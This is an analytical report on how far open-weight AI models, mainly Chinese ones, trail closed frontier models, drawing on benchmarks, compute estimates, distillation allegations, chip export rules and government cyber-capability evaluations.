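Gradient argues that followers catch up where training data is public or a computer can check the answer, and stay behind where the skill comes from experts whom closed laboratories pay. This conclusion suits Gradient's business, because it is looking to invest in start-ups that help companies build on their own expertise. Still, a near-tie on a private test is hard to explain if only the test's secrecy matters.

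Epoch AI accepts that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and gives this as one reason its estimate of a four-month average lag may be too short. In September 2026 it tested models on assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, a task few developers are likely to have prepared for, and found open-weight models about seven months behind. That is only slightly longer than the six-month lag it found under its strict matching rule.

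### How evaluators can underrate a follower

A model's score depends partly on *elicitation*, the work an evaluator does to get the best performance out of the model through prompts, tools and settings. Laboratories do this for their own models, while outside evaluators usually have less time for it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates open weight models' maximum capability" because the institute did not optimise it for those models.

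Small choices in how a test is run can change a score by more than the gap between two models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower. GPT-5.5's lead on those tests was less than two points.

Evaluators also limit how many *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, it can use in each attempt. A low limit could hurt a model that needs more of them to reach an answer. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short hacking tasks. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. Token limits therefore don't seem to explain the lag on those tasks, though CAISI used different limits and a different set of tasks.

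Anyone can host an open-weight model, and some hosts do it badly. To keep private test questions from leaking, evaluators often avoid the developer's own servers, especially Chinese ones, and rent the model from another company. Faulty software at that company can lower the scores slightly without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers. For GLM-5.2 it used a compressed version, apparently the one Z.ai serves to customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that compression hadn't hurt the model's performance much.

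CAISI and UK AISI had less control over their tests of Kimi K3, which they ran before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the hosting arrangement allowed them to run only some of their tests, and that the overall cyber estimate came from the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. The estimate had a larger margin of error than those for other models. Official scores for the same model can also differ by more than their stated error. The assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, whereas a CAISI report earlier that month had given it 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9.

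The largest effect may come from the agent software, or *harness*, that gives a model its tools and keeps it working through a long task. Using its own harness, Moonshot reported 88.3% for Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Vals AI measured 80.9% with the harness it uses for every model. By CAISI's formula, the difference is about 100 points, or nearly two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

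Closed models also do better in software harnesses built for them, so correcting only the follower's score would be wrong. In its own comparison, Moonshot ran each model in the harness that suited it best, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Using the same harness for every model is a fairer test of the models alone. But the best harness is more relevant for judging what someone could do with a downloaded model, because that person can choose it too.

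CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The public versions refuse more requests, so the gap between what an ordinary customer can do with a closed model and what anyone can do with an open-weight one may be smaller than the gap CAISI measured in its hacking tests.

### The criticism of CAISI

CAISI, which evaluates AI models from China, a rival country, belongs to the US Department of Commerce. The department also restricts the supply of American computing power to Chinese companies and, as Tom's Hardware reports, recently tightened the rules on renting it abroad. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, discussed risks to US national security alongside the test results. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and contrasts the widening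 gap in CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro with the roughly constant gap in the Intelligence Index.

A political agenda could favour either result, because a long lag suggests that export controls work and a short one is an argument for tightening them. In July 2026 CAISI published a shorter lag of about six months for GLM-5.2, and said that the model had resisted hijacking attempts better than other open-weight models.

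The objection to private tests is stronger, because nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, which accounts for much of the difference between DeepSeek's assessment and CAISI's. In May CAISI promised a detailed description of the test, but its July report still described it in two sentences. Publishing the questions would ruin the test, but CAISI could let an independent evaluator inspect or run it.

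ARC-AGI-2 scores are easier to check because the ARC Prize Foundation also runs the test. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis noted that the foundation's scores were 85% for GPT-5.5 and about 69% for Opus 4.6, each about 6 points higher than CAISI's. CAISI averages the results differently, but the gap between the two models is 16 points in both sets of scores. This supports CAISI's testing of American models but does not confirm its 46% score for DeepSeek.

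CAISI has responded to the charge of picking convenient benchmarks by saying that it committed to its suite in advance and did not choose tests by their results. The full results support this to some extent, since they include the mathematics and science tests on which DeepSeek did well. But CAISI's chart comparing the two suites shows only those of its own benchmarks on which DeepSeek's model was behind, which makes the contrast look starker than all nine results would. Committing in advance also doesn't guarantee a balanced suite, and CAISI's gave heavy weight to a single set of visual puzzles.

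Evidence from outside government makes it unlikely that political bias produced the eight-month estimate. The LessWrong analysis found a similar lag on a mostly different set of private benchmarks, and Epoch AI's strict rule gives six months on mostly public ones. However, the lag on the Intelligence Index was close to DeepSeek's figure of two months.

A model can also match a rival on one test and trail it on another in the same field. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai published both results, but a reader who saw only the CyberGym scores would miss the gap on ExploitBench.

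### How large is the error in months?

Estimates based on public tests probably understate the lag on balance. In the LessWrong analysis, switching from public to private tests added about four months to the lag, but the analysis has flaws that probably exaggerate the difference, so a correction of two or three months seems more likely. Replacing Epoch AI's tolerant matching rule with a strict one adds another two months. The Terminal-Bench result suggests that better software could shorten the lag by up to two months, or by less if the closed models had the same advantage.

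If a published lag of four months is based on public tests and a tolerant rule, the true lag could therefore be anywhere from about two months to about nine, and is most likely six or seven. A lag from a suite that includes held-out tests needs less correction. Its error is probably about two months either way, so CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro would put the true lag at six to ten. These ranges are rough judgements, not statistical intervals, and apply to general capability. The lag for a single skill, such as legal research or mathematics, can fall outside them.

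## How do followers keep pace with less computing power?

Followers usually match a frontier model some months later with roughly a tenth of its training compute. They need less because methods improve in the meantime, they can copy ideas that the leaders have already tested, and some allegedly train on the leaders' own models. It is hard to tell how much each factor contributes, partly because almost every compute figure for a closed model is an outsider's estimate.

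### How outsiders estimate training compute

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, anyone can count the operations. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter in use, and learning from it takes about four more, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × training tokens

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, uses 37 billion. Training a model that uses that many parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, the model that R1 builds on, took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

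Closed developers rarely publish either number. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes another method, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice (typically 30 to 50% in large runs). OpenAI reported using about 2,500 days of chip time to train its image model iGPT-L on Nvidia's V100, which can perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 30% of top speed, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

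The last resort is to estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve to models with known compute and uses it to infer how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. Because these estimates assume that capability follows compute, they can't help show whether it does, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of any study of the relationship.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for a selection of models, with their ECI scores from May 2026. Each estimate has a confidence label that stands for a 90% range, which is a factor of 3 either way for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". The label describes the least certain of three entries (compute, number of parameters and size of the training data), so a compute figure may be more certain than its label indicates.

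| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 144.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |
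| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 144.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 142.2 |

Epoch AI estimates that training the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the figure for V3.2 but about a seventh of the figure for GPT-5. Grok 4's training run remains the largest Epoch AI knows of. The leaders have probably trained larger models since, but nobody outside those companies has a reliable figure for them.

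These numbers cover the final training run and any earlier model it builds on. They leave out experiments and abandoned runs. They also leave out the compute used to build any stronger model whose outputs the developer trained on, so distillation makes a follower look more efficient than it would be on its own.

### Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek-V3.2 came out 4.8 months after Grok 4 and nearly matched its ECI score, although Grok 4 used an estimated 119 times as much compute. The uncertainty ranges of their May 2026 scores overlap almost entirely. But an earlier edition of the index put DeepSeek-V3.2 2.8 points behind, or about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, so calling the two models level slightly overstates DeepSeek's performance.

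The ratio is much less certain than the scores. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the labels imply a 90% range for the ratio of about 2 to 7,500. The upper end is not believable, because it would mean xAI ran more than a million Nvidia H100 chips for a year. The lower end is harder to rule out. Grok 4 almost certainly used more compute than DeepSeek-V3.2, but these figures alone cannot establish whether it used ten or a hundred times as much.

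If the 119-fold difference in compute is right, general algorithmic progress can explain only part of it. Researchers measure this progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability, and published estimates run from about 3 to 60 times less. Over the 4.8 months between July and December, a rate of 3 a year cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.5, and a rate of 60 cuts it by a factor of 5. Even the fastest estimate leaves a factor of more than 20 unexplained.

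Much of the rest is probably specific to xAI. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. GPT-5 supports this, since it came out four weeks after Grok 4 and scored 2.6 points higher with an estimated eighth of the compute. Grok 3 appears even less efficient. In Epoch AI's earlier table, it scored slightly below the original DeepSeek-R1 with about 90 times the compute, even though Epoch AI dates R1 two and a half months earlier. Some of that difference must come from R1's training to reason at length, which raised scores with little compute.

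A more typical pair is Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek model came out three months later, scored within 0.2 points of Claude, and used about an eighth of the compute. Algorithmic progress over those three months would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8, which leaves a factor of 3 to 6 to be explained by other things. The error ranges are wide enough that the two models could have used the same amount of compute. But the estimates for the Chinese models in the table are well below those for the American closed models, and the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

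### Why catching up costs less than leading

A frontier developer doesn't know which ideas will work, so it has to try many of them, often at considerable scale, and these experiments use most of its compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

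| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If a follower could skip all of the exploration, it would pay only for the last column. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip rental (between $1.50 and $3 an hour) and utilisation, a run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's would cost very roughly $5 million to $24 million. That is tiny next to OpenAI's research spending and small next to Z.ai's budget.

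But the followers do not skip the experiments. Denain and Wu expected companies further from the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Without its video models, even MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, though this is a lower bound because some of the research spending was also for video. With three companies and wide error margins, the data establish only that followers still do a lot of experimenting. They may do it more cheaply because they know which directions are worth exploring, but we can't tell from the shares in the table.

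The evidence that ideas spread quickly is stronger. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1 in 2024, several laboratories released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used a tenth of o1's compute, though the o1 figure is a guess. Sometimes a follower gains a lot just from knowing that something is possible. Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs or talk informally, and when companies publish papers.

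The same essay argues that any of this is unlikely to favour followers enough to offset a tenfold gap. Any American company can adopt the compute-saving methods that DeepSeek has published, which include a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs and a recipe for reinforcement learning. Leaders can also test more ideas, and some ideas, such as the Transformer design behind most current language models, save proportionally more compute in larger runs. A shortage of chips may push a company to risk trying unusual methods, but it also makes it harder to test whether they work at scale.

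The argument seems right about who is likely to invent things. It is less convincing about copying, because a leader's trade secrets are worth a lot to a company that lacks them, while a follower's papers mostly describe cheaper ways of doing what the leader can already do. Copying also cannot remove the lag entirely. The essay points out that a follower who knew a new model's recipe on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own.

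Followers can shorten even that wait if they already have a suitable base model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* describes DeepSeek's summer 2026 update to V4-Flash, the smaller counterpart of V4 Pro. The architecture and size stayed the same, and the gains came from additional post-training (the stage after a model has learned from general text). DeepSeek claims that the updated model beats the preview version of V4 Pro on several coding and agent tests.

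### What distillation contributes

American companies and officials have accused several Chinese developers of distilling leading developers' models in breach of their terms. By March 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, attributing more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax alone. In September it reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters article in The Business Times, reports that OpenAI has made similar accusations against individuals associated with Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3.

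Moonshot rejects this account of Kimi K3. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July 2026 that the gains came from original changes to the architecture. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai immediately responded to Reuters's questions in November. The accused companies have generally denied the claims or not commented, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

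The allegations come from competitors and from a government with a stake, and outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's logs. Some independent evidence comes from a Reuters review, mentioned by GSMinfo, of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements. It concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems. That supports the general allegation, though not any particular claim about Kimi K3. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because the web is full of text written by Claude, and a model could learn to do this from that text.

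The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but much worse on developing software exploits. Training mostly on Claude's answers could explain this gap, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and the model would have seen few examples of that skill. A simpler possible explanation is that exploit development needs specialised training that Moonshot had not done. DeepSeek V4 Pro also trailed on hacking tasks.

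The strongest evidence that followers depend on distillation may be reports that some slowed down when the leaders made it harder. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that new safeguards had slowed both companies. One of them said Moonshot had switched to distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become difficult to use. These accounts are anonymous, and a company that has missed a deadline might want to blame someone else. But if the safeguards did slow these companies, the companies were probably relying on the data.

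Epoch AI reviewed distillation experiments in which developers trained small Qwen models on DeepSeek-R1's answers. R1, with 37 billion parameters in use, scored 97.3% on the MATH benchmark and 71.5% on the science test GPQA Diamond. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters, about a fifth as many, scored 92.8% on MATH but only 49.1% on GPQA Diamond. This suggests that distillation can make a model much smaller with little loss in mathematics, but that broad knowledge does not compress nearly as well.

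Broader comparisons suggest that distillation reduces the compute needed by several times. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, using a process that included distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models that taught them, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. None of these cases measures training compute directly. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by several times but does not close it. The factor of 3 to 6 left over in the comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 is consistent with savings of that size, but other differences between the companies could also explain it.

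Distillation uses little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A leader that wants to prevent distillation therefore has to detect a small share of suspicious requests among those from ordinary customers. But a developer still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task, and distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. A follower also can't distil a model that nobody has released, so distillation can shorten the lag but can't put the follower ahead.

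### Chips that followers rent abroad

More efficient training explains why followers need fewer operations, but they still need chips to perform several septillion of them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the best chips to China. Until late 2026, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy these chips could rent time on them in other countries, and official guidance seemed to allow this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity was a service and fell outside the export rules. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as exports to China fell.

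Some followers rely on rented computing power. MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research computing, and Moonshot rents the chips it trains on, preferably from overseas providers. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Smuggling is harder to assess. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300, a chip system under export controls, but the company could have rented the hardware rather than smuggled it. According to the National Law Review, some of the chips shipped to Southeast Asia probably went on to China, but companies had little reason to smuggle while renting seemed lawful. If that is right, tighter rental rules will make smuggling more attractive.

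### What could widen the gap

The Commerce Department changed its rules on 19 November 2026 to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 750 H100s, summed over any data centres that work as one network. Centres that already exceed it have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand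 and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

A rough calculation suggests the threshold is restrictive. At 30 to 50% of top speed, 750 H100s would need 130 to 220 days to perform the 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations of DeepSeek-V3.2, and 180 to 300 days for Kimi K2.5. That is too slow for a company that wants to release a major model every six months and also needs chips for experiments. Renting an amount below the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres would help with experiments, but probably not with a single large run.

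Enforcement is uncertain. BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, although it had previously advised the opposite and had lobbied for a law to give it this power. A data-centre operator could use that history in court. Moonshot has also stepped up efforts to rent in Europe, but the rule applies there too, so renting there would help Moonshot only if licences are available or enforcement is weak. Suppliers appear to be taking the rule seriously so far. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

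Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. The Business Times reports that the company then aimed for the end of the year and that the rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot released Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 six months apart. It expects the gap to grow to twelve months or longer if it loses all overseas computing power, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. All of these dates come from unnamed people, and the Moonshot estimate is for the worst case.

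A delayed flagship model does not necessarily lengthen the lag by the full delay, because developers can release smaller updates in the meantime. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro less than four months after K3. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models three or four times as large. If these smaller updates keep improving, the lag will grow more slowly than the schedule of major releases suggests.

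Defences against distillation could also be less durable than they look. Anthropic and OpenAI detect and block suspicious accounts, and developers increasingly hide a model's full chain of reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is now struggling with this. But Moonshot's reported switch to Google and Meta suggests that when two companies defend their models, followers mostly move to a third, as long as it sells access to a model of nearly the same quality. A leader could stop distillation more reliably by keeping its best model to itself or a few selected customers, but it would lose revenue.

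Chinese chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's Ascend processors, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, compared with 5 × 10¹⁶ for Nvidia's Rubin, and moves data to and from memory about a fifth as fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Huawei could partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since electricity is less of a constraint in China than chips are.

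The gap in total compute may matter more than the gap in final training runs. Qian cites estimates by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that pre-training fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training rose from about 5% to 55%. Post-training involves much trial and error, so developers with spare chips have an advantage. The shift also makes the usual compute estimates less informative, because multiplying parameters by training tokens captures little beyond pre-training.

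Leaders are adding compute quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Much of that spending goes to serving customers rather than research, but the revenue helps fund the next model. A follower with few chips has to choose between serving users and running experiments. Qian notes that the shortage also makes Chinese laboratories less attractive to researchers, who have less freedom to test ideas there. Leaders can also run more copies of better models to speed up their own research. In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI judged that effect noticeable but not yet decisive, and thought it could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

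The effect of the November rule should appear in releases from the spring of 2027 onwards. Denain and Wu match a company's compute spending with the models it releases a quarter later, so models from December 2026 mostly reflect chips that followers could still rent freely.

### Does compute predict a lag in months?

A simple calculation shows what to expect if compute and general algorithmic progress were all that mattered. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose that methods also improve by a factor of *a* each year, that everyone has the same methods, and that a follower always has 1/R of the leader's compute. The follower then matches the leader's older model after L years, where

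(5 × a)^L = R, so L = ln R / ln(5a)

The table uses the slowest and fastest published rates of algorithmic progress.

| Leader's compute advantage (R) | Lag if methods improve 3× a year | Lag if methods improve 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.9 months | 2.3 months |
| 10× | 10.2 months | 4.8 months |
| 30× | 15.1 months | 7.2 months |
| 120× | 21.2 months | 10.1 months |

For a tenfold advantage in computing power, the predicted lag is 5 to 10 months. This roughly matches the general lags of Chinese models in 2026, which most careful estimates put at 4 to 8 months. If distillation reduces the effective advantage to about threefold, the predicted lag falls to 2 to 5 months. The observed lag is therefore consistent with either slow algorithmic progress and a lot of distillation or fast progress and hardly any, so we can't infer from it how much distillation matters.

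The calculation is more useful for estimating changes in the lag. Doubling the leader's compute advantage adds one and a half to three months. If the new rules froze followers' training compute for a full year while the leaders' grew fivefold, the lag would increase by three to seven months. A follower that started six months behind would end the year nine to thirteen months behind. This is an extreme case, since followers will find some more compute, but it suggests that export controls can plausibly add months to the lag and are unlikely to add years within the next year or two.

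A company's compute is a poor guide to how far it trails the frontier. Grok 4 used more compute than any other known model and at best briefly matched the frontier, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, was 14 months behind in June 2026. gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2 used similar amounts of compute, yet they are almost six ECI points apart, or about five months of frontier progress. OpenAI chose to release a modest open model, while DeepSeek was trying to build its best. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the difference, because the estimates for such models are among the more reliable ones.

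A compute gap is thus reasonable evidence of how far a group of followers trails over a year or more, give or take several months. For a single company, the lag at its last few releases is a better guide than its compute, unless its chip supply has just changed, as Moonshot's may have.

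## Is the lag different for dangerous capabilities?

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 trailed the closed frontier by about four to seven months in hacking, the dangerous capability that researchers have measured best. This is close to their lag in general capability. There seems to be no published estimate of the lag in biology, and there are only rough proxies for it in long autonomous tasks.

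The hacking estimates all concern Chinese open-weight models. They predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka found in December 2026 to be 93 days behind in general capability, so they may be slightly out of date.

### Short hacking tasks and simulated networks

UK AISI has tested AI models on hacking since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail. It used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill. UK AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task.

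GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the most capable closed models four months earlier, in February. Their results were similar at all four difficulty levels, although the top level had only eight tasks, which is a small sample. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other kind of test is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model has to work through from start to finish without human help. One of UK AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out just under seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which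 was seven months older and not the best hacking model of its time, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was more than seven months.

UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell from the results whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or is bad at carrying out any long plan. In the second case, a follower could close much of the gap by getting better at long tasks in general, without special training in hacking.

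The lags of four and five months on the narrow tasks are shorter than the 6 to 10 months UK AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but the lags on the ranges are not clearly shorter. Nobody outside the institute can check the 2025 results because they came from internal evaluations. But UK AISI used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones, which avoids the changes in tests that make most comparisons over time unreliable. This comparison is probably the best evidence that any lag has shortened since DeepSeek-R1.

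A lag in months also leaves out price. On the narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

### Measuring hacking by task length

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* applies METR's idea of a time horizon to hacking. It uses several public benchmarks and 291 new tasks, and ten security professionals helped estimate how long the tasks take a human expert. It reports horizons of 3.1 to 3.2 hours for the best closed models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6. Z.ai's GLM-5, an earlier model than GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

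The length of tasks the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and GLM-5's lag is also 5.7 months. If the researchers estimated the lag from that trend, GLM-5 could complete tasks about half as long as the closed models could.

The token limit affects this measure more than the lag does. When the researchers gave GPT-5.3-Codex another try at the tasks it had failed, with a limit of 10 million tokens, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the recent rate of doubling, that is about ten months of progress. Some of the gain must come from having a second try, but the result still means that the 5.7-month lag holds for one token limit, and a follower with a high limit could outscore a leader with a low one.

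### The jump of spring 2026

UK AISI matched GLM-5.2 to closed models from February 2026 and earlier, but the frontier was much higher by the time it published. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. UK AISI called the two models' results "some of the largest jumps in AI cyber capability" it had observed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, presumably after Mythos Preview, to finish one of the institute's multi-step simulations.

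The jump widened the score gap immediately but did not change GLM-5.2's lag. That lag was four months counting from the February models that GLM-5.2 resembled, or 2.3 months counting from the first closed model that was clearly better, apparently Mythos Preview on 7 April. Neither count shows how long a follower would need to make the same jump, and UK AISI warned that its result could not predict this.

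Moonshot's Kimi K3, presented on 16 July, was the first follower after GLM-5.2 that might have made it. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and found it "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". The table shows the results on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, the public benchmark of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The ExploitBench percentages come from The Decoder, which gives more precise figures.

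| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most serious outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network exercise, The Last Ones, in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten. A one-in-ten success rate still matters because an attacker who can try many times may need to succeed only once. However, failed attempts on a real network could alert somebody, while the exercise has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small and weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in.

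The two institutes did not convert these results into months, but their figures imply a minimum lag. CAISI had measured 57% for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, compared with Kimi K3's 32%, so Kimi K3 was at least 3.3 months behind when it came out. The lag is longer if an earlier closed model would also have scored above 32%. Kimi K3 completed the network exercise at least once about three months after Mythos Preview did, assuming that The Last Ones was the simulation Mythos Preview finished. It had not caught up with anyone at completing the exercise reliably.

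### Did GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and presented it as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted Mythos models. Its main evidence was a narrow lead over Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on the CyberGym benchmark.

The claim is true of that benchmark at most, and even there the difference between the models is too small to matter. EvoLink, a company that resells access to AI models, noticed that Z.ai's announcement gives GLM-5.3 a score of 84.5 but its Chinese documentation gives 83.5. Mythos 5 scored 83.8, so the lower figure would put GLM-5.3 slightly behind.

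On ExploitBench, Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 more than 20 points behind Mythos 5.

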